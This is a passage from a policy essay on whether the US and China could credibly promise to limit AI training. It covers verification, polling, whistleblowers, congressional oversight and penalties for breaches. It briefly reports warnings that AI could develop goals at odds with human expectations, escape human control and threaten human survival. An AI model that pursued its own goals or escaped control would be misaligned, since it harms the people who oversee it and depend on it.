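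Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allowed. The theory implies that a close follower is a difficult partner, because one secret training run might be enough to take the lead. A country several years behind would gain much less from the same breach.

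Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that before the two governments could warn each other about serious incidents, each would have to require its own large AI companies to report them. Triolo was discussing the incident channel, but a training limit would need similar rules, since neither government can vouch for companies whose work it doesn't know about.

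China already has some of these rules. Developers must register most new public-facing models and pass a series of tests before releasing them (Chan 2026, *China is scared of AI*). But a laboratory that trained a larger model for its own use, or for the army, would have no public release to register. Even if Chinese officials knew about the model, they might not tell Washington. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on China's handling of Covid-19, that after a major AI security incident Beijing would not tell other countries what had happened.

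Since few people in China could punish Xi for a breach, Washington would have to judge whether he wanted the limit himself. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, doubts that he would. American companies worry that AI systems will soon improve themselves faster than people can control. Chinese companies have less computing power and think this is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that create psychological dependence, and social unrest. Chan asks why they would accept a slowdown when they see no crisis coming and their companies are trying to catch up.

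There are signs that this could change. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) relays the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may represent only the journal's view. If Xi came to share that view, though, Washington would have a better reason to trust him than any penalty his colleagues could impose for breaking a promise.

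Chan also notes that cybersecurity is one of two large-scale AI dangers that have received special attention in China. A Chinese promise to prevent destructive AI cyberattacks should therefore be easier to believe than a general promise to slow down, because Beijing would be protecting its own networks.

### Beijing's doubts about an American promise

Chinese officials and newspapers voiced their suspicions in September, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. His essay said this would require cooperation with China, and that the United States should keep its restrictions on selling China the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's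 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

The state newspapers were blunter. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes *China Daily* as calling three American AI leaders' support for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". A senior Chinese security official also accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their AI advantages to hold back innovation elsewhere.

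Beijing had heard American company executives propose restraint, but no American government had offered to limit AI training. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that might let China overtake the United States.

In terms of the tying-hands game, Beijing cannot infer what the United States wants from Amodei's combination of a slowdown and chip restrictions, because either a government sincerely worried about safety or one that wanted to freeze its lead might propose it. A limit that Chinese inspectors could check would be more informative, because a government that hoped to dominate China would be reluctant to let the inspectors stop it.

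Beijing might also hold the American government responsible for what private companies do. Patell and Guest cite research by W. Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that played the board game Go better than any person. These military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power. If an American company secretly exceeded a training limit, officials who thought this way would probably conclude that Washington had cheated, even if the White House hadn't known.

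An American president would therefore need some legal power over companies to make the promise convincingly. A law passed by Congress would bind the companies and, unlike an understanding between two leaders, would still apply under the next president.

China's doubts about runaway AI could make an American promise easier to accept. Officials who think a decisive advantage is unlikely, or many years away, have less to fear if the United States breaks its word. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), many Chinese people see warnings about runaway AI as remote and distinctly Western, and officials might respond to a rogue system by simply cutting the power.

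But if Chinese leaders were persuaded that such systems are close, they would have a stronger reason to limit their own companies. They would also find an unverified American promise less reassuring and demand more proof that the United States was limiting its companies. Brian Tse, who heads the safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts already largely agree on the risks and differ over how to describe and rank them. Chinese leaders would react in both ways if they came to agree with their own experts.

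### Would the public punish a breach?

Many Americans want slower AI for their own reasons. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

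A training limit is unusual among promises to a rival because most American voters favour the policy itself. Chaudoin found that voters care more about a policy than about whether their leader promised it. A president who broke the limit would speed up a technology that most Americans already think is moving too fast.

However, most Americans also think the United States must develop AI faster than China, according to a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most also preferred to slow AI development down, and few wanted to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that these views did not closely follow age or party. If both countries kept a training limit, these voters could have slower AI development without losing the lead. But a president caught breaking the limit could say he had acted to stop China from winning, and would probably persuade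 some of them.

It is hard to tell how many Americans would forgive a breach. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half said competing with China was a highly important goal for AI policy, well below the share who said the same of human control. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with China highly important, so Trump's supporters may be the people most willing to forgive a breach.

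Trump also has little approval to lose on AI. In September, 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of it and 67 percent disapproved. Those who disapproved could still vote against his party, but 39 percent of adults said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI. Adults who trust neither party might be angry about a breach and still see no reason to vote for the opposition.

Polls in China give much less evidence that the public wants restraint. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reported that 69 percent of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, but did not name the survey. *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?*, a Bulgarian summary of a CNN report, compares China with the United States. In an Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents found AI products and services exciting, compared with 33 percent of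 Americans. In an Edelman survey, 86 percent of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what was right, compared with 39 percent of Americans.

The figure for trust is probably too high, since Chinese citizens express more support for the authorities when researchers ask them directly. The figures for AI may be less distorted, because liking a chatbot is not a sensitive opinion. But a person can enjoy AI products and want the government to forbid dangerous ones. The surveys do suggest that a Chinese leader who secretly broke a training limit would have little to fear from public dislike of AI.

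None of these surveys measured how people would react to a broken promise. An experiment could do so by telling some people that their government had exceeded an agreed training limit and others that it had done the same amount of training with no agreement in place. The difference in approval would show how much the promise itself mattered. Researchers could also vary whether the breach put the country ahead, to see whether citizens would still disapprove when it did.

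### The people who build the systems

Engineers and scientists would know about a secret training run long before voters did. Suppose 200 people in a company know about it, and each has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them talks is about 87 percent. If each has only a 0.1 percent chance, it falls to about 18 percent. So whether a leader faces the high rate of discovery in the earlier example or the low one could depend on a small difference in how willing employees are to talk.

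American employees would find it easier than Chinese employees to disclose a breach. They could go to a newspaper or a congressional committee, and the CNN report describes whistleblowing as routine in the United States. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the technology research firm Omdia, said that Chinese people instead tend to trust the government to step in if something goes wrong. Trusting the government would not help if the government itself had ordered the breach.

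If a Chinese engineer told a foreign journalist that Beijing had broken its promise to restrain AI, Washington would learn of the breach, but Chinese censors could keep the news from the public. The disclosure would make foreign retaliation more likely but hardly change the penalty China's leaders would face at home.

Employees must also want the limit to hold. Researchers at Anthropic have warned that powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction, so some American staff might see a breach as a danger to everyone. Others would have careers and shares that depend on building the next model.

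In a blog post that spread widely in September, Liu Shengyu, a Chinese researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, wrote that if he slowed down or sabotaged his company's training, other companies' models would develop anyway. He therefore felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available to everyone.

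Liu is only one engineer, but his reasoning shows how a training limit could change an employee's motives. If he believed that American companies had stopped, he would lose his main reason for carrying on. If he suspected them of cheating, he might regard a secret Chinese run as self-defence and say nothing about it. Employees may therefore be more willing to report their own government's violations if they trust the other government to comply.

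Some company leaders have a direct interest in opposing a limit. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A company with that goal would probably lobby against a limit, and might welcome a government that ignored one.

### Making a breach more costly

A written agreement would help a domestic audience most where people are free to quote it, as Trump's opponents were when he left the Iran and Paris agreements. In China, officials who favoured restraint could cite the text in an internal argument, but it would not protect them if Xi had already decided to break the agreement.

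The text would also have to define a breach. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident was. The new incident channel still lacks such a definition. Patell and Guest show how a definition can fall short with a 2014 American bill that would have required the president to consult Congress about any "significant armed conflict". The bill defined this as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A limit on computing power could have similar gaps if it counted each training run separately, because a developer could split one large run into several smaller ones.

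If both governments published the same text, neither could tell its citizens that it had promised less than its rival thought. Joint publication would probably matter more in the United States, where people who learned of a breach could act on it. But hawks in both countries would learn exactly what their leader had given up, and they might reward him for taking it back. Publication therefore strengthens a promise only if supporters of restraint outweigh its opponents.

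American law could make a secret breach easier to discover. A president normally must tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, or give it afterwards "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest narrowing these exceptions and ending a status that lets the Pentagon describe its most secret programs to only a few members and staff of each committee. They warn that changing the rules for AI weapons could also make rivals fear that such weapons were coming.

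With these reforms, more people who had not approved a breach would know about it. The members of Congress could not lawfully publish what they learned, but they could question officials in private or refuse to fund the program. China has no independent legislature that could do the same.

Patell and Guest also consider penalties that don't depend on public anger. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. China could in principle do the same. The arrangement would fail if the chips were worth less than the gain from cheating, or if the owner became strong enough to take them back. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such a scheme today.

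Independent detection would do most to strengthen the promise in both countries, because it does not depend on what citizens think. Suppose again that cheating is worth 20 to a leader, and that his own public would not punish him. If he were caught, he would lose 30 from the other country's response. With an 80 percent chance that inspectors would catch him, he would expect to lose 24 by cheating and would keep to the limit. With a 20 percent chance, he would expect to lose only 6 and would break it.

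In September, 22 political leaders, from 20 countries and the European Union, called for mandatory testing and outside review of the most advanced models, and asked the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance. The Tribune noted that neither the United States nor China had signed. CNA reported that China had not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic had advocated, and relied instead on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

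Both governments also have reasons other than cheating to keep inspectors out. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued the AI talks because they gave Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably fear that inspectors would learn the same things, even if China had kept to the limit.
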